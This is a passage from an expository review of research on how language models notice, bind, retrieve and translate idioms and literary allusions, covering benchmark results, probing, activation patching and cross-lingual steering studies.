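Wang and Di's results seem to suggest the opposite. They classified the models' translations by strategy and found a clear preference for domestication, which means adapting a text to the readers' own culture. For example, where the novel has the proverb that even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice, DeepSeek-R1 used a Japanese saying that you can't wave a sleeve you don't have.

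The two findings can both be true. Yuan and colleagues compared a model's default translations with its other translations, whereas Wang and Di classified each translation by itself. A model could replace many Chinese images by default and still translate more literally than it does when told to adapt freely. The language pair may also matter, because Wang and Di studied only Chinese to Japanese. Either way, the rule that models translate literally by default is too broad to explain a particular mistake.

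### Failing to notice an allusion

Researchers can test noticing more directly with allusions, because they can ask a model to find the reference instead of pointing it out. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs Through Persian Allusions* (Nobakhtian, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models this way on 200 couplets of classical Persian poetry.

They tested eleven models in three ways. In the knowledge test, they named each of 127 allusions from the poems and asked the model to explain its source, meaning and story. An expert accepted only complete and accurate answers. In the multiple-choice test, the model read a couplet and picked the allusion from five options, or said there was none. In the open-ended test, it had to identify any allusion without a list of options.

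| Model | Explains the allusion when named | Picks it from a list | Identifies it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.1% | 92.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.9% | 74.0% | 39.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case because it could explain all 127 allusions, so the 39 couplets it failed on must have involved allusions it knew. But the poems are hard for people too. Two teachers of Persian literature who labelled the allusions independently agreed on 84.5% of them, so Claude's score of 80.5% isn't far from what one expert might get against another's labels. The difficulty of the poems doesn't account for the results of Llama, which could explain nearly all the allusions but identified fewer than half.

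In one example, the poem refers to the story of Yusuf and Zulaikha, the Joseph of the Bible and Quran and the woman who desired him. When other women saw how beautiful Yusuf was, they cut their hands instead of the fruit they were holding. DeepSeek-R1 could tell this story and chose it correctly from a list, but it missed the allusion in a couplet that mentioned cut hands and a bergamot without naming the characters.

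Nobakhtian and colleagues also used 75 new texts, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that alluded to the same sources in unfamiliar ways. DeepSeek-V3's unaided score fell from 64.0% on the poems to 46.6% on these texts. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.0%. Writing out reasoning gives a model more text in which the source can appear. Reasoning seems to help translation less. In CanMT, a reasoning mode raised overall scores by only 0.09 to 0.18 points, and Wang and Di found no general advantage for reasoning models.

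The Persian study didn't involve translation, so its failure rates don't carry over directly to translation. Even its open-ended instruction warned the model that the text might contain an allusion, which translators are rarely told. On the other hand, a model could translate a couplet well without being able to name its source, like the student from Beijing with the Cao Cao saying.

### The trouble with asking

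Asking a model "What does 说曹操，曹操到 mean?" shows it where the phrase begins and ends, and suggests that the phrase needs explaining. When translating, the model has to notice both by itself. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model can retrieve the meaning with this help.

Multiple choice reveals even more, since one of the options is the meaning. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, picked the right Persian allusion 74.0% of the time but could explain only 44.9% of the allusions. One poem described a friend whose head was raised on the gallows for revealing secrets, which alludes to the execution of the mystic Hallaj. QwQ-32B didn't know the allusion but chose the right option anyway, probably because "gallows" appeared in both the poem and the option. CanMT's questions make this shortcut harder because their wrong options also resemble the right one. But a model can still use clues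 elsewhere in the sentence, as it could have done with 心眼.

A model can also answer correctly while making little use of the sentence. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked models what idioms meant in sentences and dialogues that used them either figuratively or literally. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning 97.0% of the time for figurative uses but only 35.2% for literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 40.2%. Without any context, both models picked the figurative meaning about 98% of the time, so the figurative sentences barely tested whether they used the context.

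The wording of the question may have encouraged this. "What does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition, and a person might also give the idiomatic meaning, even after reading about a real bucket. The answers are a poor guide to translation because the question pushes the model towards the figurative meaning, while a request to translate may leave it closer to the literal wording. Measuring inside the model during translation avoids this problem, because nobody has to ask about the idiom.

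## Whether the words of a phrase are bound into one unit

Language models often have to join pieces together, because many words reach them in fragments. Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to compass directions. Researchers call recovering the whole word *detokenisation*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2022 on how early layers handle split and compound words, and presents it as a hypothesis about phrases too. If a model binds "kick the bucket" into a unit, it may use the same mechanism. But most of the experiments use single words and names.

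### How models reassemble split words

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on two Llama models to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no comparable drop. After those layers, the probes could no longer reliably identify "Star", or even "Wars", from the activation at "Wars". The researchers suspect that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the film.

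They turned this into an "erasure score" for any stretch of text. For each token, they took the probability that a probe gave to the correct answer at layer 1 and subtracted the probability at layer 9. Drops for tokens inside the stretch raise the score, and drops for tokens before it lower the score. For "Star Wars" in "He watched Star Wars", treating each word as one token, the calculation has five terms:

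score = [drop("Wars" at "Wars") + drop("Star" at "Wars") − drop("watched" at "Wars") − drop("watched" at "Star") − drop("He" at "Star")] / 5

If the first two drops are 0.7 each and the other three are 0.1 each, the score is (1.4 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.22. The subtraction is meant to prevent part of a longer unit from scoring highly. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", and the fragment "gary" scores lower if information about "Cal" also fades.

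In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7B. About 45% of these sequences were split words or names, but the method found less than 2% of the split words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, which has a larger vocabulary and splits fewer words, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. Its high-scoring sequences included literal phrases such as "by per capita income" and "thank you for your understanding". The score therefore seems to detect frequently repeated wording, whether or not it has a special meaning. Feucht and colleagues mention "break a leg" as the kind of phrase a model might store, but they didn't test idioms.

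Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for a representation of the whole word at its last token. They copied the activation there into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. For most words this worked with activations taken after three to five layers, although some needed up to 15. For 23% of the words that Llama-2-7B normally splits, it failed at every layer. The model may not store those words as units, or this method may fail to read them out.

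A simple classifier could distinguish real words from shuffled fragments with 89% accuracy at the last token but only 61% at the token before it, so familiar neighbouring tokens don't explain the result. The feed-forward networks also mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals, it was right 88% of the time. Removing the few feed-forward contributions that pointed to the country's name reduced accuracy to 41%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 74%.

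*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows how models combine the pieces of a split word. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that end in the same token, such as "po-or", which Llama-2-7B reassembled well, and "err-or", which it reassembled badly. They copied the output of one early attention step from the run on the first word into the run on the second. On average over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between failing to represent the first word and representing it properly. With pairs that begin alike, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the feed-forward output also closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found the same two roles in all twelve models they tested.

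When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output, the representation of the word improved smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had described the second step as looking up a stored word, but we'd expect a simple lookup to succeed or fail abruptly.

Busigin and Pinter also tried the ordinary two-word sequences "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed only 6% of the gap for these, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The model evidently treats pieces of a word differently from words that are merely adjacent. We don't know where "kick the bucket" would fall between the two, and the method would be hard to extend to it. They judged success by comparing each split word with the model's representation of the same word as a single token, and no single token means "kick the bucket". Comparing it with "die" wouldn't be a fair test, because a model could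 bind the idiom into one unit and still represent it differently from "die".

Some evidence suggests that early layers store the wording of idioms. Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Haviv and colleagues gave two older models, BERT and GPT-2, idioms with the last word missing. Interfering with the early feed-forward layers suppressed the models' memory of idioms they could otherwise complete, while interfering with later layers did not. Models could store famous quotations in the same way. But the experiment doesn't show that those early layers supply the idioms' meaning.

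### Copying the wording or the meaning

To translate a phrase, a model has to carry information from the source text to the position where it is writing the translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of attention head that do this: token heads, which copy the next token exactly, and concept heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning.

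To find the concept heads, the researchers used names and words such as "waxwing", which the model receives as "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads whose output just before "w" made "ax" more likely one step later. A head that copies one token at a time should not have this effect.

They then knocked out each kind of head. Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without its token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. When they knocked out 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping "not without pleasure".

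The concept heads' output doesn't seem to be specific to any one language. In another experiment, the researchers recorded this output while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then copied it into a run translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

This suggests one way literal translations could arise. When a concept head attends to "bucket" in "kick the bucket", it might copy the meaning "pail" or the meaning "die", depending on what earlier layers had built at that position. If they hadn't combined the three words, the head could copy only "pail". This is plausible, but Feucht and colleagues tested word-level translation, so it remains a guess for idioms.

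Copying only the meaning of a phrase can lose an allusion. A model that relied on concept heads alone might translate King's "Five score years ago" as "a hundred years ago" and lose the allusion to Lincoln.

### Idioms in older translation models

The study by Dankers and colleagues is still the closest to our question. They compared figurative and literal uses of the same kinds of phrase while models translated them. They used about 37,000 English sentences containing 1,482 idioms from MAGPIE, a collection in which people labelled each use as figurative or literal. Seven models translated the sentences into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish.

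The researchers had no human translations to compare with, so they sorted the output automatically. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal equivalent of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. By this measure, the models translated 76% to 82% of idioms used figuratively word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% of those used literally.

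Annotators who checked a sample of the figurative examples agreed with 74% to 97% of these labels. The labels don't measure whether a translation is correct, so a translation labelled a paraphrase can still be wrong. For example, the Dutch model translated "take a back seat" as a phrase about the rear seat of a car, which counted as a paraphrase.

A lack of training examples is only part of the explanation. Dankers and colleagues found that human translators had paraphrased 54% of the idioms in the Dutch portion of a collection similar to the models' training data, but the model paraphrased only about half of those.

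To look for binding, Dankers and colleagues measured how much attention the noun in each phrase received from the phrase's other words. This attention was higher in figurative idioms than in literal phrases, and highest in the idioms that the models paraphrased. Words in figurative idioms also attended less to nouns elsewhere in the sentence. When the decoder wrote a paraphrase, it attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the marker at the end of the sentence. Other research suggests that a model attending to this marker takes in very little information. Dankers and colleagues concluded that the encoder signals that the phrase is an idiom, and the decoder then produces the paraphrase largely from memory.

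High attention to a word doesn't guarantee that the word has much influence, so they also stopped all other words from attending to one noun in one layer and measured how much the other activations changed. Blocking an idiom's noun affected the rest of the idiom most when the model went on to paraphrase the idiom. Blocking a noun elsewhere in the sentence affected figurative idioms less than literal phrases. The effects were small, but they agreed with the attention results in all seven languages.

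It is odd that models draw less on context for a figurative idiom, since context distinguishes it from a literal use. Dankers suggests that the models may have memorised translations for some phrases without learning when to use them. The pattern may not be specific to idioms. Dankers cites later work by Lim and colleagues, who found that attention to context is generally weaker for passages that are hard to translate.

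### Are the mistranslated idioms bound?

The most informative examples are the figurative idioms that the models translated word for word. If the words of these idioms were bound as tightly as those of the idioms the models paraphrased, the models must have formed the unit and then failed to use it. If the words were bound no more tightly than those of literal phrases, the unit probably never formed.

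Dankers and colleagues don't plot these examples separately. Their plots show the paraphrased figurative idioms, all figurative idioms, all literal phrases, and the literal phrases translated word for word. But about four-fifths of the figurative idioms were translated word for word, so the results for all figurative idioms give some indication of the results for these examples.

In those figures, figurative idioms have more internal attention than literal phrases, but the paraphrased fifth could account for the whole difference. For example, if internal attention averaged 0.20 for both literal phrases and mistranslated idioms, and 0.30 for paraphrased idioms, the average for all figurative idioms would be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22, still above 0.20.

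Two further comparisons in the paper's appendix support different conclusions. One uses only the 17,000 sentences in which the idiom has its exact dictionary form. In these sentences, the figurative idioms that were paraphrased in translation consistently had more internal attention than literal phrases, but figurative idioms as a whole did not. This suggests that the mistranslated idioms were bound about as loosely as literal phrases.

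The other comparison covers 11,000 sentences and includes only idioms that occur both figuratively and literally and that the model paraphrased in some sentences but not in others. The gap between figurative and literal uses was even wider here than in the full data. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because it uses the same idioms for both. But it excludes every idiom that the model always translated word for word. Paraphrases therefore probably make up more than a fifth of the figurative examples, and we can learn less from the average about the figurative examples that the model didn't paraphrase.

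So the mistranslated idioms were less tightly bound than the paraphrased ones, but it isn't clear whether they were bound more tightly than literal phrases. The data and code are public, so somebody could plot the missing group.

Dankers and colleagues trained probes to distinguish figurative from literal uses and tested them on idioms that weren't in the training data. The probes' scores rose through the layers to the top of the encoder. A probe that recognised only the paraphrased idioms would miss about four out of five figurative examples, so the encoder probably did mark as figurative some of the idioms that were translated literally. It's hard to say how many. Part of the probes' success came from the words alone, since they also beat chance on the starting vectors, which contain no context.

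### Erasing the difference

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Dankers and colleagues removed the information that their classifiers relied on and looked at whether the translations changed. If a classifier relies on a direction *w* in the activation *h*, with *w* a vector of length 1, the edited activation is:

*h*(new) = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

The classifier can then no longer tell the examples apart. Another classifier may still separate them using a different direction, so the researchers trained 50 in turn, removing the direction each one used. They then had the models translate sentences that the models had previously paraphrased, with all these directions removed from the idiom's activations in the lower layers of the encoder.

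Many of the paraphrases became literal after the edit. The Danish model had correctly translated "across the board" as *over hele linjen* ("along the whole line"), but now wrote *på tværs af bestyrelsen* ("across the board of directors"). The Dutch model had translated not seeing "eye to eye" as disagreeing, but now wrote about seeing no "eye against eye". The rest of the sentence usually stayed much the same, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model.

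The awkward result came from a control in which the researchers repeated the procedure with classifiers that predicted only whether the words in a phrase were more or less common than average.

| Target language | Paraphrases turned literal by erasing idiom information | By erasing word-frequency information |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
| Danish | 32% | 27% |
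| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

Erasing word-frequency information worked just as well in German and Swedish, and nearly as well in most of the other languages. So we can't credit most of the effect to information about idioms in particular. Dankers and colleagues take this as a sign that the paraphrases are brittle and that the model falls back on a literal translation when something disturbs them. It's also possible that frequency information and idiom information overlap in the activations. Removing 50 random directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

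It is also unclear what the idiom classifiers had learned. According to the original paper, they distinguished figurative idioms that the model paraphrased from figurative idioms that it translated word for word, but according to Dankers's thesis, they distinguished paraphrased idioms from *literal* phrases. If the paper is right, both groups were figurative, so the procedure may have erased information about how well the model knew each idiom.

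### What pretraining and context change

The models in that study learned from translated text. Newer systems usually start with pretraining on much larger amounts of ordinary text, where idioms are more common and appear in more varied contexts. In *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation*, Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler (2022) used 225 English idioms to test how much this pretraining helps.

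They counted literal errors with the help of a bilingual dictionary. For each idiom, they listed the dictionary translations of its words, removed the entries for any word that the human translator had also rendered literally, and checked whether the model's translation contained anything left on the list. This avoids penalising a literal translation that a person would have chosen too. They then compared a model trained from scratch with one of the same design that started from mBART, a model pretrained on text in many languages. The results for English to French were:

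| Translated examples of the test idioms in training | Literal errors, trained from scratch | Literal errors, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Some | 44.8% | 40.8% |
| Same examples, repeated 20 times | 37.1% | 28.9% |

Pretraining reduced literal errors even when the model had seen no translations of the idioms. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who are "under the weather" tend to stay in bed, even if the text doesn't show how to say the phrase in French.

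A model can make fewer literal errors and still translate idioms worse. When the researchers replaced some of the English words with random ones during training, the pretrained model's rate of literal errors on unseen idioms fell to 36.5%, but its translations of them became less accurate. It had apparently learned to rely less on the English sentence and was making things up.

Baziotis and colleagues also tested how much the models used context. They encoded an idiom's words within the whole sentence, with only the idiom present, and one word at a time, then gave each version to the decoder. For the model trained from scratch, the choice made little difference to translation quality. The decoder could do about as well with "weather" encoded by itself as with "weather" encoded in "under the weather". This is fairly direct evidence that the model made little use of the phrase as a unit, and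 it's easier to interpret than attention weights.

The pretrained model's translations got much worse with less context, so it was using something beyond the individual words. This could have been the rest of the idiom, the rest of the sentence or both. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Dankers and colleagues that paraphrased idioms interact less with their context, because they compared different phrases within a model, whereas Baziotis and colleagues compared different models. A pretrained model might use context more in general and still treat the idioms it knows best as fairly self-contained.

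Pretraining on a far larger scale hasn't eliminated the problem. In April 2025, Dankers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate into Dutch a sentence about chickens coming home to roost. The model wrote that the chickens came home to rest, although it could identify the mistake when asked. It translated the sentence correctly when told to identify any formulaic language first. That instruction didn't reveal the idiom or its meaning, so the model may have failed to treat the words as a phrase. But telling it to translate figuratively where needed also worked, so a habit of translating literally could explain the error just as well.

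### Units without the right meaning

"Hot dog stand" is also a unit. English speakers know it as the name of a kind of place, and a model might well bind its three words as tightly as those of "kick the bucket". But anyone who knows what a hot dog is can work out what the stand is for. A translator can safely translate "stand" literally, though in many languages a literal translation of "hot dog" would be wrong. Evidence that a model binds the words of a phrase together can't show which parts are safe to translate literally.

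A model can also bind words into a unit but give that unit the wrong meaning. "To boot" means "as well", but Dankers and colleagues' Dutch model repeatedly translated it as *opstarten*, the verb for starting up a computer. The model had apparently treated the two words together as an infinitive, and the study's method counted the result as a paraphrase.

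## How the figurative meaning is retrieved and competes with the literal one

A model can bind a phrase and still get its meaning wrong, as with "to boot", so a study of retrieval needs a measurement that depends on the idiom's meaning. Asking a model to finish the phrase tests only the wording.

Some earlier work relied on completion because its subject was memory. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested whether four models from the GPT-2 and BERT families could supply the missing last word of 814 English idioms. They left out idioms such as "it's raining cats and dogs", where one word makes another easy to guess. GPT-2 medium got 45% right. When a model had memorised an idiom, the missing word rose to the top of the model's ranking in earlier layers, while its probability stayed near zero. In later layers the probability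 rose steeply, to above 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary text. The same two phases appeared when models completed facts such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", so they seem to be typical of memorised text.

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested recall of idioms' wording and understanding of their meaning in six languages. GPT-4o chose the right meaning from five options for 93% of the Chinese idioms whose last word it could supply, and for 80% of those whose last word it couldn't. Remembering the wording helped, but the model usually picked the right meaning without it, perhaps sometimes by working out the meaning from the idiom's words.

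### Two scores for one sentence

Oh and colleagues measured an idiom's meaning by what comes after it. They took 245 English idioms from a psychological study, all with literal readings that people had rated as plausible, and put each into a sentence that stops just before giving a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the next word is "old" or "sick", the sentence is about dying, but if it is "angry" or "mad", the sentence is probably about kicking a real bucket. They cite a 2023 paper by Tian, James and Son, along with the work on completion, as earlier attempts to explain how layers turn separate word vectors into something richer.

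To find such words for every idiom, they used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. It wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). The researchers then compared the scores that this model gave to each possible next token after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the figurative list, and the 20 that the literal paraphrase favoured most became the literal list. For any sentence *s*, the two scores are sums of probabilities:

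F(*s*) = Σ *p*(*w* | *s*), where *w* runs over the 20 figurative words

L(*s*) = Σ *p*(*w* | *s*), where *w* runs over the 20 literal words

After changing something inside the model, the researchers computed each score again and subtracted the old value, which gives ΔF and ΔL.

Suppose the model gives "old" a probability of 0.12, "sick" 0.10 and the other 18 figurative words a combined 0.13. Then F = 0.35. If the literal words add up to L = 0.25, the remaining 0.40 belongs to words on neither list. An experimenter knocks out one component, and F falls to 0.05 while L rises to 0.41. So ΔF = −0.30 and ΔL = +0.16, and the other 0.14 that F lost went to words on neither list.

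The lists vary in quality. For "bit off more than he can chew", the literal list sensibly includes "hungry", "thirsty" and "starving", and the figurative one "confident" and "ambitious". But "greedy" is on the literal list, though greed would explain taking on too much work just as well. For "up the creek", the figurative list includes "new", "long" and "day", which have little to do with being in trouble. Averages over many idioms are therefore more reliable than the scores for a single idiom, which can be misleading.

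### What the early layers contribute

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers. Working one layer at a time, Oh and colleagues took the output of the attention step, or of the feed-forward network, at the positions of the idiom's words and replaced it with its average over all the idiom sentences.

Knocking out the attention step in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16 on average, which are the changes used in the example above. Knocking out the feed-forward networks in the first few layers had a similar effect. From about layer 4 onwards, knocking out either component at the idiom's positions changed almost nothing, so the model had apparently already added the necessary information at those positions.

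Replacing an output with its average over idiom sentences, instead of with zero, should keep whatever the idioms have in common, including any general signal that a phrase is an idiom. It removes the information that distinguishes "kick the bucket" from "up the creek". The fall in the figurative score is therefore evidence of retrieval in the sense used here, and not just of marking.

The researchers also ran the knockouts on the two paraphrases, which contain no idiom. Removing the feed-forward network in layer 0 damaged all three kinds of sentence, as we'd expect if that layer does basic processing on every word. Removing the layer 1 network damaged the idiom sentences significantly more than the paraphrases.

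Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for retrieval. Probabilities add up to one, so when the figurative words lose probability, other words must gain it. In the example, if the words outside the figurative list shared the freed 0.30 in proportion to what they already had, the literal score would rise by about 0.12 even if the model had suppressed nothing. Whether the observed rise of 0.16 is more than we'd expect without suppression depends on the starting values.

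They next looked for attention heads whose removal lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. Of the 20 heads they selected, 14 are in the first two layers. They then copied the activations of these heads and of the early feed-forward networks from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. After this change, the model processed "He would kick the container because he was so" more like a sentence about dying. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed both by less than 0.01.

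This shows that the early components can bring the figurative reading into a sentence that lacks it. However, 16 of the 20 random heads listed for comparison are in layer 4 or later, where knockouts at the idiom had little effect anyway. Random heads from the first few layers would have been a fairer comparison. The effect also varied widely, with an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The figurative score is a sum of probabilities, so it can't rise by more than 1, and if it had never fallen, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.38. The copied activations must therefore have made the figurative reading less likely for some idioms.

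Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found a similar sequence in another small model, Google's Gemma 2-2B, using eight English idioms. Gomes measured the cosine similarity (which is 1 when two vectors point the same way) between the activations at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4 it was about 0.6 for the idiom, but below 0.45 for altered versions such as "a slice of cake". Attention between the idiom's words mattered mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the resemblance to the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Adding a comparison with an unrelated meaning, such as "That was late", would help check whether the idiom had moved towards "easy" in particular.

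One attention head in Gemma mattered for six of the eight idioms. A head determines where to attend by comparing a "query" vector from the current word with a "key" vector from each earlier word, and in this head those vectors were specific to each idiom. The match was 72 between "bucket" and "kicked" and 70 between "boat" and "missed", but only 10 between "bucket" and "missed". Gomes concludes that the head has no universal idiom direction and matches different words in each idiom. At this early stage, the model seems to rely on memorised phrases.

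### Two routes to the next word

The early layers process the idiom at its own positions, but the model predicts the next word from a later position, "so". Information from the idiom can reach that position directly, through attention to "kick the bucket", or indirectly, through a word in between. Oh and colleagues focused on "because", the first word after the idiom, and found that after layer 4 the activation there resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one.

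To test the indirect route, they copied the activation at "because" from one of the paraphrases into the idiom sentence. To test the direct route, they replaced the activations at the idiom itself but restored the original activation at "because". The largest changes in any layer were as follows.

| What the researchers changed | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|
| "Because", copied from the figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
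| "Because", copied from the literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| The idiom only, copied from the figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| The idiom only, copied from the literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The last two rows show that the direct route carries mainly the literal reading. Removing the literal information from it lowered the literal score by 0.25, whereas removing the figurative information lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. It is less clear that "because" is a mainly figurative route, since its two rows are nearly symmetrical and most of the support comes from the separate finding about which paraphrase the activation resembled. The same preferences appeared in the three other models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B).

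So both the literal and the figurative reading persist through to the model's final prediction. They reach it by partly different routes, and the balance between them helps determine the next word.

### What context changes

In a second set of experiments, a sentence before the idiom made one reading more likely. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests kicking. The researchers kept only examples in which each context raised the intended score, so the results describe cases where the model used the context successfully.

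After a figurative context, knocking out the early feed-forward networks at the idiom nearly reversed the reading. The figurative score fell by as much as 0.62 and the literal score rose by up to 0.66, even though the model could still attend to the sentence about the rattling breath. Context evidently wasn't enough to produce the figurative continuation without what the early layers had retrieved from the phrase.

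The results after a literal context are more surprising. Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.33. The score must therefore have averaged at least 0.33 beforehand, so the figurative words still had a third or more of the probability after the passage about the vending machine. This is similar to the "double-take" Gibbs proposed for people. It may also help explain why the much larger models that Almheiri and colleagues questioned so often gave the idiomatic meaning of phrases used literally.

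The model then at least partly corrects this early reading. When the context was literal, knocking out the attention steps in layers 3 to 7 raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one, so those steps had been shifting the balance towards the context. In another test, Oh and colleagues made the idiom's words attend to activations from the opposite context. This changed the reading mainly in layers 2 to 6 when the original context was literal, but the effect began in layer 0 when it was figurative. Context therefore matters from the start, and the middle layers refine the reading if the context conflicts with the meaning the model has retrieved.

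### Retrieved, then outweighed

A model can therefore retrieve the figurative meaning and still translate the expression literally, because the literal meaning had more influence on the output. This is "meaning outweighed" in the earlier list of five causes of a literal rendering, and these experiments give some evidence that it happens. For example, if the figurative words together have a third of the probability and the literal words have half, greedy decoding will probably choose a literal word.

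Oh and colleagues didn't ask the models to translate anything, so their study can't show how often this causes mistranslations. In their task, a model has to give a reason why someone "would kick the bucket", which requires the sense of the whole phrase. Translation requires accounting for each part of the source sentence, which might make a model attend more to the idiom's own words and so rely more on the direct, mainly literal route. This is a guess, but the same methods could test it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) already uses activation patching on models as they translate, although its sentences are plain ones such as "I saw the heavy bag".

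The averages also hide the most informative cases. A model would have a low figurative score for an idiom it had never learned, and a fairly low one for an idiom it had learned but favoured reading literally. Knocking out the early layers would lower the second score but could hardly lower the first. Separating the idioms by whether the figurative or literal score was higher before the knockout would help distinguish those the model doesn't know from those it knows but reads literally.

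The four models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All the idioms are English and make sense literally. An idiom that doesn't, such as "shoot the breeze", might produce much less competition between the literal and figurative meanings. The lists allow only one figurative meaning per idiom, although "break the ice" can mean starting a conversation or easing tension. A knockout puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

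### A direction shared between languages

The early layers seem to retrieve particular phrases, but a model might also have a more general representation of non-literal language. If so, something learned from idioms in one language might work in another. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm, using four models and six languages (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German).

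For each language and figure of speech, they collected up to 500 figurative examples and the same number of literal image captions. They averaged the model's activations over each set at one layer, subtracted the literal average from the figurative one and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v*. They then gave the model a new literal caption, asked it simply to continue the text, and added the direction to the activation *h* at every position of the prompt:

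*h*(new) = *h* + *β* *v*

They set *β* to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so the intervention was strong. They used another model to classify whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 93.5% of a sample of 800.

When the direction came from a different language, the results over all 408 comparisons were:

| Figure of speech | Without the direction | With it |
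|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Average over all comparisons | 12.1% | 20.4% |

This direction is unlikely to contain the meaning of any particular phrase, because each average included hundreds of idioms and their meanings should mostly have cancelled out. In one case, a direction calculated from Spanish idioms led Llama to write that a boy who had just hit a baseball "grinned from ear to ear". The direction made the model more likely to use an idiom, but the choice of idiom must have come from the caption and the model's knowledge of English.

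The effect may not be specific to idioms. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues with English and Chinese continuations, using the average of other languages' directions for the intended figure of speech raised the success rate from 16.1% to 25.3%. Using the average of those languages' directions for the *other* figures raised it to 22.8%, so nearly three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on using the right figure. For two of the four models, using the right figure made almost no difference.

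That fits a general mark of non-literalness, but the direction might also partly steer the model away from writing like a caption. The literal examples were image captions, which are plain descriptions, while the figurative examples came from other kinds of text, including tweets. Liu and colleagues checked this by taking the literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones and testing the directions on Wikipedia sentences within each language. In Qwen3-8B, the gain for idioms grew from 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but the gain for metaphors disappeared.

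For metaphors, they had more success with pairs of sentences that meant nearly the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence compared a man's words to daggers and the second said plainly that they had hurt a woman. A direction derived from 50 such English pairs raised the rate of metaphors in Chinese continuations from 49% to 83%. They didn't run the equivalent test for idioms, which would be useful here.

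The push also raised the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that were mostly or wholly incoherent, from 1.5% to 20.9% across languages. Because the experiment tests writing, it can't show that a model uses the same direction to recognise an idiom when reading.

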